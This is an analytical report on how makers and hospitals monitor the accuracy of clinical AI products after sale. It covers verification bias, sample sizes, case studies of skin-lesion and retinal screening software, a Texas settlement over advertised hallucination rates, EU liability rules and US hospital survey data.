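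In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to use health data only on certain grounds. One covers the quality and safety of medical devices, but EU or national law must set the terms. Organisations must also collect data for a stated purpose and collect no more than they need for it. The UK has kept similar rules. One radiologist told Chow and colleagues that the biggest challenge in monitoring was finding a consistent way to agree on what data the hospital could share. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* notes that some countries forbid health data to leave their territory, so the location of the vendor's servers can matter.

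Collecting as little patient data as possible can make monitoring worse. Skin Analytics, a London company, sells the NHS a product called DERM that assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports an early evaluation of DERM by a team that included company staff. The team explained that it did not record patients' sex or ethnicity because it collected only the data it needed to evaluate performance. It therefore couldn't check whether DERM missed more cancers in women than in men, and said it would reconsider its approach.

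Contracts can settle some of this in advance. Thomas and colleagues found that hospitals vary in who owns the necessary data or can access it. They advise vendors to agree before launch on how to define the final diagnosis, where it will come from and how often they will report. A vendor can also offer a discount for the results. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the body that advises the NHS on new technology, lists a price of £38.20 for a DERM assessment with an online review by NHS staff, or £35.90 if the hospital shares the later biopsy results. A hospital with 5,000 referrals a year would save £11,500, which might pay for some of the staff time needed to extract the results.

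Cuocolo and colleagues write that some vendors rely on hospitals to report performance data voluntarily from time to time, and recommend that institutions collect it systematically instead. They also describe products for which a diagnosis would not show whether the product was right. Software that reconstructs a clearer image from scanner data can be judged only against an image made without AI, which hospitals do not routinely produce.

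The delay before a diagnosis is confirmed is harder to negotiate away. A radiologist reads a head scan within hours or days, but a patient with a suspicious mole may wait weeks for a biopsy and then for the pathologist's report. If the software calls a cancer harmless, the patient may not return until much later. A vendor that calculates sensitivity this month will therefore be missing some confirmed diagnoses, but waiting two years for them would delay the discovery of any fault by the same amount.

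### When only flagged patients have the confirming test

Suppose the figures for the imaginary hospital's head scans described a skin product instead, with 10,000 lesions, 300 of them cancers, and 270 of the cancers flagged. Flagged patients have a biopsy and everyone else goes home. The biopsies confirm only the 270 cancers the product flagged, so its measured sensitivity is 100%. If ten of the 30 patients with missed cancers return within a year, the figure falls to 96%. It reaches the true 90% only when all 30 have come back. Statisticians call this verification bias. It mostly doesn't affect head scans because a radiologist reads every one, but it would if a hospital let software clear scans on its own.

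*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) shows how this bias can affect real figures. The study followed the 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed in its first three months at Salford, near Manchester. Among the 353 lesions with a biopsy result, DERM's sensitivity was 95.3% and its specificity 21%. The specificity is low partly because dermatologists biopsy only the harmless lesions that resemble cancer, which leaves the obviously harmless ones out of the calculation.

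The reported sensitivity may be too high for a related reason. The published percentages imply that DERM identified 141 of 148 confirmed cancers. A dermatologist reviewing images remotely discharged another 231 lesions without a biopsy. If five of those were cancers that DERM missed, its sensitivity would be 92%.

The usual remedy is to test a random sample of unflagged patients. With skin cancer, as Thomas and colleagues say, it would be unethical to biopsy everyone whose lesion looks harmless, so a dermatologist's opinion has to serve as the reference standard for those patients. In *Response*, a later reply to critics, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that dermatologists working from images catch 94.9% of cancers, which means this reference standard would miss about one in 20.

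### When the alert changes the outcome

An alert that leads to early treatment can make an accurate product look inaccurate. Suppose a ward score flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would end up in intensive care without extra treatment, and misses another 20 who would also end up there. Its positive predictive value is 40% and its sensitivity is 67%. If nurses respond quickly and keep 15 of the 40 out of intensive care, the records will show that 25 flagged patients and 20 unflagged ones went there, so the positive predictive value will appear to be 25% and the sensitivity 56%. A ward that ignored every alert would have reported 40% and 67%. If the vendor retrains its model on records from the ward that responded, the model may learn that patients like the 15 are at low risk and stop flagging them.

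*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run AI systems, describes this problem as particularly important in clinical settings. Counting treatment as proof of illness doesn't solve it, because any alert that persuaded a doctor to treat would then count as correct. A clean measurement requires patients whose doctors didn't see the score. A hospital gets such patients in a silent trial before launch. After launch, it would have to withhold some alerts at random, which is hard to justify to patients once staff believe the alerts help.

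### What the image reader's vendor would notice

The table compares three years at the imaginary hospital: a normal year, one in which the image reader's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, and one in which its specificity falls from 95% to 90%. Nothing else differs between the years.

| | Normal year | Sensitivity falls to 80% | Specificity falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds | 30 | 60 | 30 |
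| Flags | 755 | 725 | 1,240 |
| Share of flags that are right | 36% | 33% | 22% |
| Share of all scans where the product is right | 94.9% | 94.6% | 90.0% |

A vendor with a cloud product could see only the number of flags. By chance alone, a hospital with a stable product would have between about 700 and 810 flags in a year, so a drop from 755 to 725 would attract no attention. Even if radiologists told the vendor whether each flag was right, the share of correct flags would fall only from 36% to 33%, which is also within ordinary variation. Missed bleeds double, but nobody can count them without looking at unflagged scans. The fall in specificity, by contrast, would be obvious within weeks. Counting flags is therefore a poor way to catch missed disease, though it works well for the kind of fault that made the Scottish breast-screening product recall too many women.

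The vendor needs roughly 140 confirmed bleeds to estimate sensitivity directly, as noted earlier. That figure comes from a standard formula, 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d², where p is the expected sensitivity (90%), d is the margin of error (five percentage points) and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The exact result is 139 bleeds, and the vendor would expect to find that many in about 4,600 randomly chosen scans. A margin of two points would require about 860 bleeds, or nearly three years of the hospital's scans.

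A vendor needs fewer bleeds to detect a large fall in sensitivity. If it knows that sensitivity used to be 90% and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, about 70 bleeds give it a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 80%. The hospital sees that many in about three months.

### Substitutes for a diagnosis

A vendor without diagnoses can watch for changes in the product's inputs. If a hospital's images suddenly become darker, or its patients 20 years older, accuracy may have changed too. But accuracy can also change when the inputs don't. If radiologists start reporting tiny bleeds that they used to ignore, the product will miss more of what they call a bleed, even though the scans and the product's behavior are the same. Images can also change in ways that don't affect the product, and with thousands of scans a statistical test will pick up trivial changes.

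Clinicians' agreement with the product is another substitute, but some of the radiologists interviewed by Chow and colleagues pointed out that not everyone records it. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system in which doctors can rate any AI result as they review it. Suppose doctors rated 15% of the results, and 78% of those ratings were positive. If they had rated everything, the share of positive ratings could have been anywhere from 12% to 97%. Ratings like these can still help a vendor find individual errors, because a negative rating opens a questionnaire about the reason.

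For radiology, the most promising substitute is a language model that extracts the diagnosis from the radiologist's report. Radiology Partners, a large US radiology group, uses this method before and after it deploys a product, as its director of clinical AI explained in Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment*. Researchers at Emory ran a small model on their own computers to read the reports of 8,966 scans for lung clots and 14,637 head scans. AuntMinnie's *CMIMI* reports that the head-scan product's sensitivity was 92.2%, close to the 93.6% in its maker's FDA filing. The lung-clot product's sensitivity was 80.3%, compared with 93% in the filing, while its specificity was higher than in the filing. Some of the shortfall may come from the language model's errors, but a gap of nearly 13 points would justify checking the missed cases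 by hand.

A larger study used ChatGPT-4 Turbo to monitor Aidoc's product for brain bleeds on 332,809 head scans from 37 US practices. Radiologists reviewed 200 randomly selected cases to provide the reference standard, according to *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (2025). *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection*, a summary of the study, reports that the odds of a false flag were about seven times as high on Philips scanners as on GE ones. A vendor could act on that finding, which required combining reports, flags and scanner details.

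Checking 200 cases is not enough to validate the language model, because even if it made no mistakes in them, its true error rate could be as high as 1.5%. In the earlier registry example, mistaking 1% of normal reports for bleeds made a sensitivity of 90% look like 69%. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a sensible precaution in a system by Coombs and colleagues, which extracts diagnoses from de-identified reports. When the report and the product disagree, hospital staff inspect the case locally and send back the corrected answer. This would remove most of the false bleeds in the registry example, since nearly all of them would appear as disagreements.

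### The argument for testing with few confirmed cases

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that monitoring should work like a formal experiment, in which whoever does the monitoring states in advance the acceptable loss of accuracy and the acceptable rates of false alarms and missed declines. They criticize current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive, and cite a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA.

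That discipline would improve most of the practices described so far, but the number of cases it requires depends heavily on the acceptable loss. Suppose the image reader's vendor decides to act only on proof that sensitivity has fallen by more than five points. If sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, the vendor needs about 340 confirmed bleeds for a four-in-five chance of proving a drop that large, and the hospital sees only 300 a year. Showing with the same chance that sensitivity has fallen at all would take about 70.

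Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that diagnoses are often late, costly or unavailable, so they call for methods that get as much information as possible from a few confirmed diagnoses. One is to check the results at intervals and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Another is to choose which cases to confirm. If 20 of the image reader's 30 missed bleeds were among the tenth of unflagged scans with the highest scores, a radiologist could find them by rereading about 925 scans, compared with about 6,200 to find as many at random. But if a new scanner makes bleeds almost invisible to the software, the missed ones will have low scores, so the vendor would also have to check some low-scoring scans.

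Their framework first tests whether the data have changed, and tests accuracy only if it finds a change. The first step is weak because tests of the inputs, which need no diagnoses, can't detect a shift in what doctors count as a bleed. Detecting that shift takes confirmed diagnoses, which the vendor lacks. The paper describes many of these difficulties as open problems, so it is better read as a standard for monitoring than as a method a vendor could install. It also leaves out generative AI.

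### Google's eye screening in India

Some vendors have measured accuracy after sale. Google and its sister company Verily make ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment), which checks photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up published after Aravind Eye Hospitals, in Tamil Nadu, India, had used ARDA to screen more than 600,000 patients.

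About once a quarter, the team randomly sampled roughly 400 images from those ARDA had read for all its customers. The published results cover 4,537 patients at 45 Aravind sites between January 2019 and July 2023. Three US eye specialists, from a pool of 20, graded each photograph. For severe disease, ARDA's sensitivity was 97.0% (margin 92.6% to 99.2%) and its specificity was 96.4%. ARDA rated four severe cases as moderate, but moderate disease also led to a referral, so every patient in the sample with severe disease was referred.

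Brant and colleagues report a miss rate of 0%, but with 146 severe cases, the true rate could be as high as about 2%. They also kept only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. ARDA classed 21% of the photographs as unreadable, compared with 13% for the graders. Those patients were referred too, but the sensitivity and specificity exclude them, so the figures understate the extra work for the clinics.

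The sample averaged about eight severe cases per quarter, too few to show quickly that sensitivity had fallen. The study's overall result for four and a half years of use is reliable, but a quarter of poor performance might not show in the average.

This follow-up was possible because graders could check ARDA's results from the photographs alone, without consulting medical records or waiting for a diagnosis. Treatment could not change what the photographs showed, and random sampling included patients whom ARDA had cleared. Having three specialists grade each of the 4,537 photographs required about 13,600 gradings. Brant and colleagues call the process costly but recommend that other companies publish such data.

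The image reader's vendor could copy the method. Its 4,600 scans would need almost the same number of readings, but a head scan has many images and takes much longer to read than one photograph. The vendor of a sepsis score couldn't copy the method, because no picture shows whether a patient had sepsis.

### Skin Analytics in the NHS

Skin Analytics had to rely on hospitals to find out whether its product, DERM, was right. Its 2023 study covered two NHS trusts, in Birmingham and West Suffolk, from July 2021 to October 2022. Staff photographed each lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM either labelled it benign or kept the patient on the urgent cancer pathway. A dermatologist working with the company reviewed every case that DERM would have discharged. Hospital dermatologists saw the other patients, and the company received the biopsy results.

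Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for 8,571 lesions. The first version of DERM recognised 165 of 173 melanomas, and the second recognised all 76. The share of benign lesions that DERM correctly cleared rose from 41–49% to 70–73%. The company's dermatologists overturned between 36% and 49% of DERM's proposed discharges. Hospital doctors later found 12 cancers among the overturned cases for the first version and none for the second. Because a doctor looked at every patient, the study largely avoided confirming diagnoses only for the patients DERM flagged.

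In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, a commentary on the DERM study, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) noted that recorded cancers in Birmingham fell from 15.9% of cases in the first phase to 8.0% in the second, with a similar drop in West Suffolk. If the true share had stayed the same, about 380 Birmingham cancers were missing from the later count. They suspected that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy and so had not yet been diagnosed. They also objected that the study did not break down the quarter of cases that DERM had not assessed.

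In their reply, Thomas and colleagues broke down the reasons. The most common were that a lesion was too large for the lens or was open or ulcerated, which DERM is not meant to assess. They agreed that biopsy delays explained the apparent drop in cancers and that more missed cases might emerge. This weakens the evidence for the second version's perfect score, which comes from the phase with the most results still pending. They said they would keep updating the figures in quarterly reports to the hospitals.

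Skin Analytics now publishes running totals. Its *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* gives a sensitivity of 97% for melanoma from December 2023 to November 2025, based on 1,889 cases, against a target of 95%. The margin of error is less than one percentage point either way. About 57 melanomas were not counted as detected, though DERM may have referred some of them under another label. The published total combines all sites, so a hospital can't find its own figure in it.

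The company could produce these results because it received the photographs directly, negotiated access to biopsy results and employed the dermatologists who checked the discharges. It also had written consent from 96.7% of patients in the 2023 study to use their data for research. Since May 2025 the company has had another reason to continue, because NICE made NHS use of DERM conditional on collecting further evidence for three years and may withdraw its guidance if the company doesn't provide it.

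The arrangement could become less informative as DERM operates with less human review. Thomas and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the evidence supported removing the second look at low-risk lesions. Earnshaw and colleagues thought this might be premature, because the human review at Salford had found four cancers among lesions that DERM called benign. In an assessment for the NHS, *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (2026), Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues estimated that DERM might let about half of patients leave without seeing a dermatologist, while missing a small number of cancers. In October 2026 Skin Analytics announced a roll-out across the NHS's South East region, which it described in *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026) as the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in the service's history. Wherever nobody reviews the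 discharged lesions, the vendor will learn of a missed cancer only if the patient comes back and someone connects the two visits.

### Why notes and reports are harder to score

An AI-drafted note is harder to score than a bleed detection, because a bleed is either present or absent, while two good doctors can write quite different notes about the same visit. If one of a note's 40 statements is wrong, the note could count as 97.5% accurate or as a failure. Errors also differ in importance, since a wrong drug dose matters far more than a wrong date for the patient's holiday. Omissions are harder to count than errors because someone must first decide what the note should have included. The vendor therefore has to choose what to count, how to weight it and what to compare the note with before it can calculate an accuracy rate.

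Doctors' corrections are an unreliable measure of a note-drafting product's accuracy, even though the software can easily find them by comparing the draft with the signed version. A doctor who signs without reading makes no corrections, so the notes that doctors checked least would appear to be the most accurate. Radiology reports have the same problem if the AI writes the first draft, because the signed report is no longer an independent answer to check the AI against.

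In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), a paper mostly by Google staff, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues recommend combining three methods: questions with fixed answers, language models that grade free text against a written rubric, and expert review. Fixed questions are inexpensive but test knowledge rather than the notes themselves, and experts are slow, so the language models would do most of the grading. They advise choosing a grading model from a different family than the model under test and checking its grades against human ones. They also expect users to change how they phrase requests as they gain experience, so a test set from before launch will gradually stop resembling real use. Records held in separate systems also limit this kind of monitoring once a product is in use.

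The FDA raised the question of monitoring in its August discussion paper on generative AI, and it is paying for a large test of language models as graders of radiology reports. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes the 18-month contract, which took effect on 22 June 2026. Cognita will have several language models grade both human-written and AI-generated reports from about a million patient exams, whereas conventional studies with human readers cover only a few hundred cases. It will look for differences between patient groups, scanner makers and rare diseases. Radiologists will examine the reports on which the models disagree most or find serious discrepancies.

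Using several models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models each miss 20% of serious errors independently, a majority vote misses about 10%, and all three miss the same error less than 1% of the time. If the models were trained on similar data and miss the same errors, the vote is no better than a single judge. Such errors also produce no disagreement, so no radiologist would see them. Cognita could measure the problem by having radiologists read a random sample of the reports that all the models approved.

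Cognita has a stake in the results of its testing. It belongs to the group around Radiology Partners, which uses AI in its own practices and could benefit from a cheap, accepted way to show that AI-written reports are safe. The contract runs until December 2027.

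## Who gains from finding faults and who pays for the search

Google and Skin Analytics measured the accuracy of their products after sale, so a determined vendor can do it, but most vendors have less reason to try. Price argues that developers have too little incentive to gather and share safety information, and that hospitals get no particular benefit from sharing what they learn.

### The vendor's calculation

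A vendor needs FDA clearance to sell a device, but clearance seldom depends on how the device performs at individual hospitals. Monitoring costs the vendor money, and it brings no extra access to the market unless the vendor has joined a scheme such as TEMPO.

The cost also grows with each customer if the vendor measures performance separately for every hospital. Suppose the vendor of the imaginary hospital's image reader has 50 customers who each pay $60,000 a year. To estimate sensitivity to within five percentage points, it has to match about 4,600 scans with radiologists' reports. If a reviewer takes two minutes per scan and earns $100 an hour, the review costs about $15,000. One pooled estimate for all 50 hospitals would use 0.5% of the vendor's $3 million revenue, but a separate estimate for each would use 25%. A vendor that is free to choose will probably pool, even though a pooled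 figure can hide one hospital's poor results.

Finding a fault costs a vendor more than searching for it. The vendor may have to notify the FDA and correct the product at every site, and rivals' sales staff can mention the recall to its customers. Suppose all this costs $500,000. If the vendor never looks, perhaps nobody will notice the fault, but suppose there is a 10% chance that an injured patient sues and wins, at a cost of $3 million. The expected cost of not looking is then $300,000, which is $200,000 less than the cost of finding the fault. Looking is cheaper only if the chance of losing a lawsuit is above one in six. The calculation leaves out patients who are harmed and never sue, because they cost the vendor nothing.

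It also leaves out what the vendor gains. A company that finds a fault early can fix it before outsiders publish it, as university researchers did with Epic's first sepsis score. Monitoring also shows engineers where the next version needs work. Doctors also say they want evidence. HIT Consultant, a trade site, reports that 88% of respondents to an American Medical Association survey called robust safety validation critical to wider adoption.

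That demand helps a careful vendor only if buyers can tell that it is careful. A purchasing committee that compared FDA records might rate HeartFlow lower for reporting its own possible errors.

### Monitoring records in an American court

Patients in the United States can sue device makers under state law. The Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* shields devices that went through premarket approval from most of these claims. Devices cleared through 510(k), which include nearly all AI devices, get much less protection. Patients suing over AI devices still have a hard case, because courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product and the vendor will point out that a radiologist also read the scan.

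Monitoring can help a vendor defend itself against a negligence claim, because the vendor can show that it checked the product and acted on what it found. The federal rules of evidence generally stop a patient's lawyer from using a later correction to prove that the original product was faulty, which lowers the legal risk of fixing a problem.

The monitoring data have no such protection. If a vendor's files show that sensitivity fell to 80% in March and that nobody acted until December, the patient's lawyer will show them to the jury. Monitoring therefore protects a vendor only if it acts on bad results. A cautious company lawyer could reasonably advise the firm either to monitor and commit money to repairs, or not to monitor at all. Many states limit the second option by requiring manufacturers to warn customers about dangers they should have discovered after sale, though a patient would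 have to prove what the vendor should have known.

### What contracts decide

The contract between vendor and hospital determines how they share the cost of a lawsuit, who may use the data and whether the hospital may publish what it finds. Contracts for clinical AI rarely become public, and the best evidence is about contracts for the record systems that came before clinical AI.

In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda described in JAMA the "hold harmless" clauses in health software vendors' contracts, which left hospitals and clinicians responsible for errors involving the software. Vendors reasoned that a trained clinician should catch the software's mistakes. In 2015 Politico used public records requests to obtain 11 contracts between hospitals and large health record vendors. All but one had a clause that could keep much information about the product, including safety problems, from the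 public.

Congress restricted these gag clauses in the 21st Century Cures Act. Under the 2020 federal rules, developers of certified health record software can't stop customers from discussing matters such as its usability, its security and their experience with it. The rules cover Epic but generally not a company that sells only an image reader, so that company's contract may still bar the hypothetical hospital from publishing a sensitivity of 80%.

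Liability caps matter as much as secrecy. Software contracts often limit what a customer can recover from the vendor to roughly the previous year's fees. If a hospital paid $60,000 a year for a product and lost a $3 million lawsuit over a missed bleed, it could recover only about $60,000 from the vendor, however faulty the product was. The patient can still sue the vendor directly, but the cap weakens the hospital's power to make the vendor pay for poor performance.

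A hospital with some bargaining power could ask the vendor for a higher liability cap in exchange for quarterly counts of flags and confirmed bleeds. Both would then have a reason to keep measuring. However, the vendor could refuse to pay after an injury because one count had arrived late.

Data clauses can give a vendor access to hospitals' records in exchange for a useful tool. Price gives the example of Cosmos, an Epic product that predicts a patient's likely outcomes from the de-identified records of similar patients. Only customers who contribute their own records can use it. Epic gets data from many health systems, which it can use to improve its other products. Smaller vendors have less to offer in return, and Price thinks it would be a problem if one company benefited most.

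Price also considers it "deeply unhelpful" to treat information about AI performance as property. A 2024 federal rule moved toward openness by making health record vendors disclose how they trained and tested the AI in their software. In December 2025 the Trump administration proposed to roll back some of those requirements.

### Pieces Technologies and its advertised error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company backed by health systems, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below one in 100,000, which is the same limit. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement by the AI.

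Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated Pieces under the state's consumer protection law. In September 2024 his office announced that the company's claims were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending Pieces patient data in real time. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company paid no penalty. It agreed to explain the meaning and calculation of any metric it advertises, and to tell customers about the training data, intended uses and known risks. The agreement lasts five years, though the Attorney General can end it after one if Pieces asks.

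Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figure. It said the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucinations, not the safety of its products, and that the industry had no common way of classifying such errors in hospital summaries. The last point is fair, and it is also why hospitals could learn so little from the advertised rate.

A severe-error rate of one in 100,000 could refer to summaries or to the statements within them. Across 5.4 million summaries, that would mean about 54 severe errors if the rate is per summary, or about 2,160 if it is per statement and each summary has 40. The rate also depends on which errors reviewers call severe. If reviewers found a false statement in 500 of 10,000 summaries but judged only one to be severe, the company could truthfully advertise a severe-error rate of one in 10,000, even though one in 20 summaries contained a false statement.

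Supporting the claim for summaries would also take a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that the severe error rate is below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to compare about 300,000 summaries with the patients' records and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. A vendor could use software for most of the reading, but would then need to know how many severe errors the software misses.

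A company that defines and counts its own product's errors, then uses the result in its sales material, gains from defining errors narrowly and not searching hard for them. Paxton's office made Pieces disclose its definitions, which would help a careful buyer. But nobody published an independent error rate, so the hospitals still did not know how often the summaries were wrong. The disclosure rule for metrics also applies only if Pieces advertises a metric, so another vendor could conclude that publishing no error rate is safest.

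### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Lawyers have long argued over whether the old directive, from 1985, covers software. The new one explicitly covers software, including AI, whether it runs on a hospital's server or in the vendor's cloud. Older products stay under the old rules, though a substantial update could bring them under the new ones.

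If the image reader misses a bleed at a European hospital and the patient goes home, that one miss does not make the product defective, because no reasonable person expects it to find every bleed. Her lawyer would have to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, for example because its sensitivity at that hospital had fallen far below the vendor's claim. Only the vendor and the hospital would hold the records needed to prove this.

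Under the directive, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence it holds if the patient presents a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the vendor doesn't comply. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. Contracts can't remove the vendor's liability to the patient.

A vendor can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It can no longer do so if the defect came from software under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A patient could argue that an image reader that fails on a new scanner needed such an update. Unless national law excludes the defence, the vendor may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but it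 can't rely on its own failure to look.

In the earlier example, the vendor saved money by not looking for faults if its chance of losing a lawsuit was below one in six. If the new rules raised that chance from 10% to 25%, the expected cost of not looking would rise from $300,000 to $750,000, above the $500,000 cost of finding and fixing the fault. These figures are invented, but the direction of the change is fairly clear.

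A court can only order a vendor to hand over records it has, so keeping no monitoring records might seem to protect the vendor. EU device law limits that protection by requiring manufacturers to plan and carry out surveillance. The EU's product liability directive also lets courts presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. Whether a missing surveillance plan counts as such a breach is untested. If courts decide that it does, many companies could face this presumption, because none of the 13 manufacturers that Dutch inspectors visited met the surveillance rules.

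The directive puts much less pressure on hospitals. National law still governs claims against a hospital for using a product badly. The European Commission proposed a companion directive that would have made claims over negligent use of AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What a hospital gains by looking

Hospitals have a more direct interest in accuracy than vendors do, because they treat the patients. Price observes that hospitals mostly try to find out what works to give better care, not to sell the knowledge. A hospital might advertise that its nurses work well with its sepsis alert, but he expects little gain from keeping such methods secret. He therefore doubts that mandatory sharing would discourage hospitals from learning what works.

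Chow and colleagues point out that section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits health care providers that receive federal money from discriminating by race, sex, age or disability, among other grounds. A hospital that uses a product without checking whether it misses more disease in some groups therefore takes a legal risk as well as a clinical one.

Price summarises his earlier work with Mark Sendak and Suresh Balu, which argued that insurers rarely reimburse hospitals for the systems that continuous monitoring needs. Poorer hospitals may be unable to afford monitoring, while richer ones may see no reason to do it. Paige Nong and colleagues, who studied hospitals' use of predictive models, found similar reasons for skipping local tests. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists them as cost, too little technical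 skill, no financial incentive, underestimating the harm, and a belief that nobody requires the tests.

### How many hospitals monitor

The main evidence comes from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of hospital information technology. The federal office for health information technology, ONC, funds the survey and published the 2024 results in September 2025. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their patient records. Of those, 58% monitored or evaluated all or most of their models after installing them, 20% did so for some or a few, and 18% did not know.

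*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same survey and gave the first figure as 58.1%. Other writers have since repeated it in a misleading form. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a share of all hospitals and links it to drift detection, which the survey questions did not mention. The figure applies only to hospitals that already use predictive AI. About 41% of all hospitals (58% of 71%) used predictive AI and monitored all or most of it.

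Even that figure probably overstates how many hospitals measure accuracy repeatedly. Respondents reported what share of their models had undergone "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" on local data. A hospital that checked each model once, a month after launch, could truthfully answer "all". The chief information officer usually filled in the form, and only 51% of hospitals responded. Huang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to reply. They weighted the results to compensate, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't respond because they had nothing good to report.

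The survey covers models that show their results in the patient record or an app launched from it, so it provides little evidence about AI that reads images. For that kind of AI, Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Becker and colleagues, in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. This percentage is almost the same as the other survey's but means nearly the opposite.

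ONC's breakdown shows large differences between kinds of hospital:

| Hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 | Monitored all or most models |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% |
| Rural | 51% |
| Urban | 62% |
| Critical access | 47% |
| Independent | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 62% |
| Government-owned | 48% |
| Non-profit | 56% |
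| For-profit | 81% |

Belonging to a hospital system matters more than size. A nine-hospital system can test a model once and split the cost among its hospitals, whereas an independent hospital pays for all its own testing. The high figure among for-profit hospitals may have a similar cause, since large chains own many of them and a head office can set one policy for the whole chain. It may also reflect what they use AI for, because Huang and colleagues found that for-profit hospitals were more likely than government ones to use scheduling tools and less likely to use models that predict outpatients' risks.

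Nong and colleagues found in the 2023 survey that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% for bias. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works, reports that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test, which makes sense, because a hospital able to build a model already employs people who can check one.

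Most of the missing monitoring, though, is at hospitals that belong to systems, which could probably afford it. About 71% of US hospitals belong to systems, and 86% of those used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Of every 100 hospitals, roughly 23 were system members that used predictive AI without reporting that they monitored most of it, and only about seven were independent hospitals that did the same. Helping independent hospitals would narrow the gap between hospitals but leave most of the missing monitoring unaddressed.

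Hospitals have also acquired more AI to monitor since then. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Hospitals with any AI used it for an average of more than nine of the 16 purposes listed in the survey. The most common purpose was drafting notes from recorded visits, at 73% of hospitals. Notes are among the hardest outputs to score.

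### What local testing costs

Few cost estimates have been published. Price cites a 2017 estimate by Sendak, Balu and Kevin Schulman that validating one kidney disease model and fitting it into a hospital's routine would cost $90,000, while building the model from scratch would have cost more than $215,000. Price uses the comparison to argue that adapting AI to a hospital is cheap by the standards of medical innovation. It is, but a critical access hospital with 25 beds still has to find the $90,000.

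The estimate is nearly a decade old and covers setting up a single model. At that price, a hospital with nine AI products would pay about $810,000. Few would need to spend that much, because record vendors' tools come already connected and a billing model doesn't need a clinical trial. The estimate also excludes the yearly cost of rechecking each product. The $15,000 of reviewer time in the earlier example is a rough guide to that cost, but it covers only one estimate of sensitivity for one product with an easy reference standard. Checking a sepsis score would cost more.

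### Payment from insurers

Price suggests that Medicare, which pays for much of American hospital care, could tie its payments for AI to reporting. Hospitals would send in performance figures and a standard account of how they use the product, including what doesn't work. Medicare already has a system for this kind of work, since it publishes hospitals' readmission rates and adjusts their payments accordingly.

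Viz.ai's stroke software was one of the few AI products with its own Medicare payment, a temporary extra sum of up to $1,040 per patient that hospitals could get from late 2020. Medicare could easily have made that payment conditional on reporting missed strokes. For products that hospitals buy from general funds, it would need to create a new payment for reporting. Paying 3,000 hospitals $15,000 each to report on one product would cost $45 million a year, so Medicare would have to choose a few risky products.

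The payment should reward reporting regardless of how good the figures are. Otherwise a hospital that checked its unflagged scans thoroughly would earn less than one that checked them carelessly, which is the problem vendors already have. Fining hospitals that don't report would be cheaper for Medicare, but the fines would fall most often on the independent hospitals that monitor least.

### Fees on vendors

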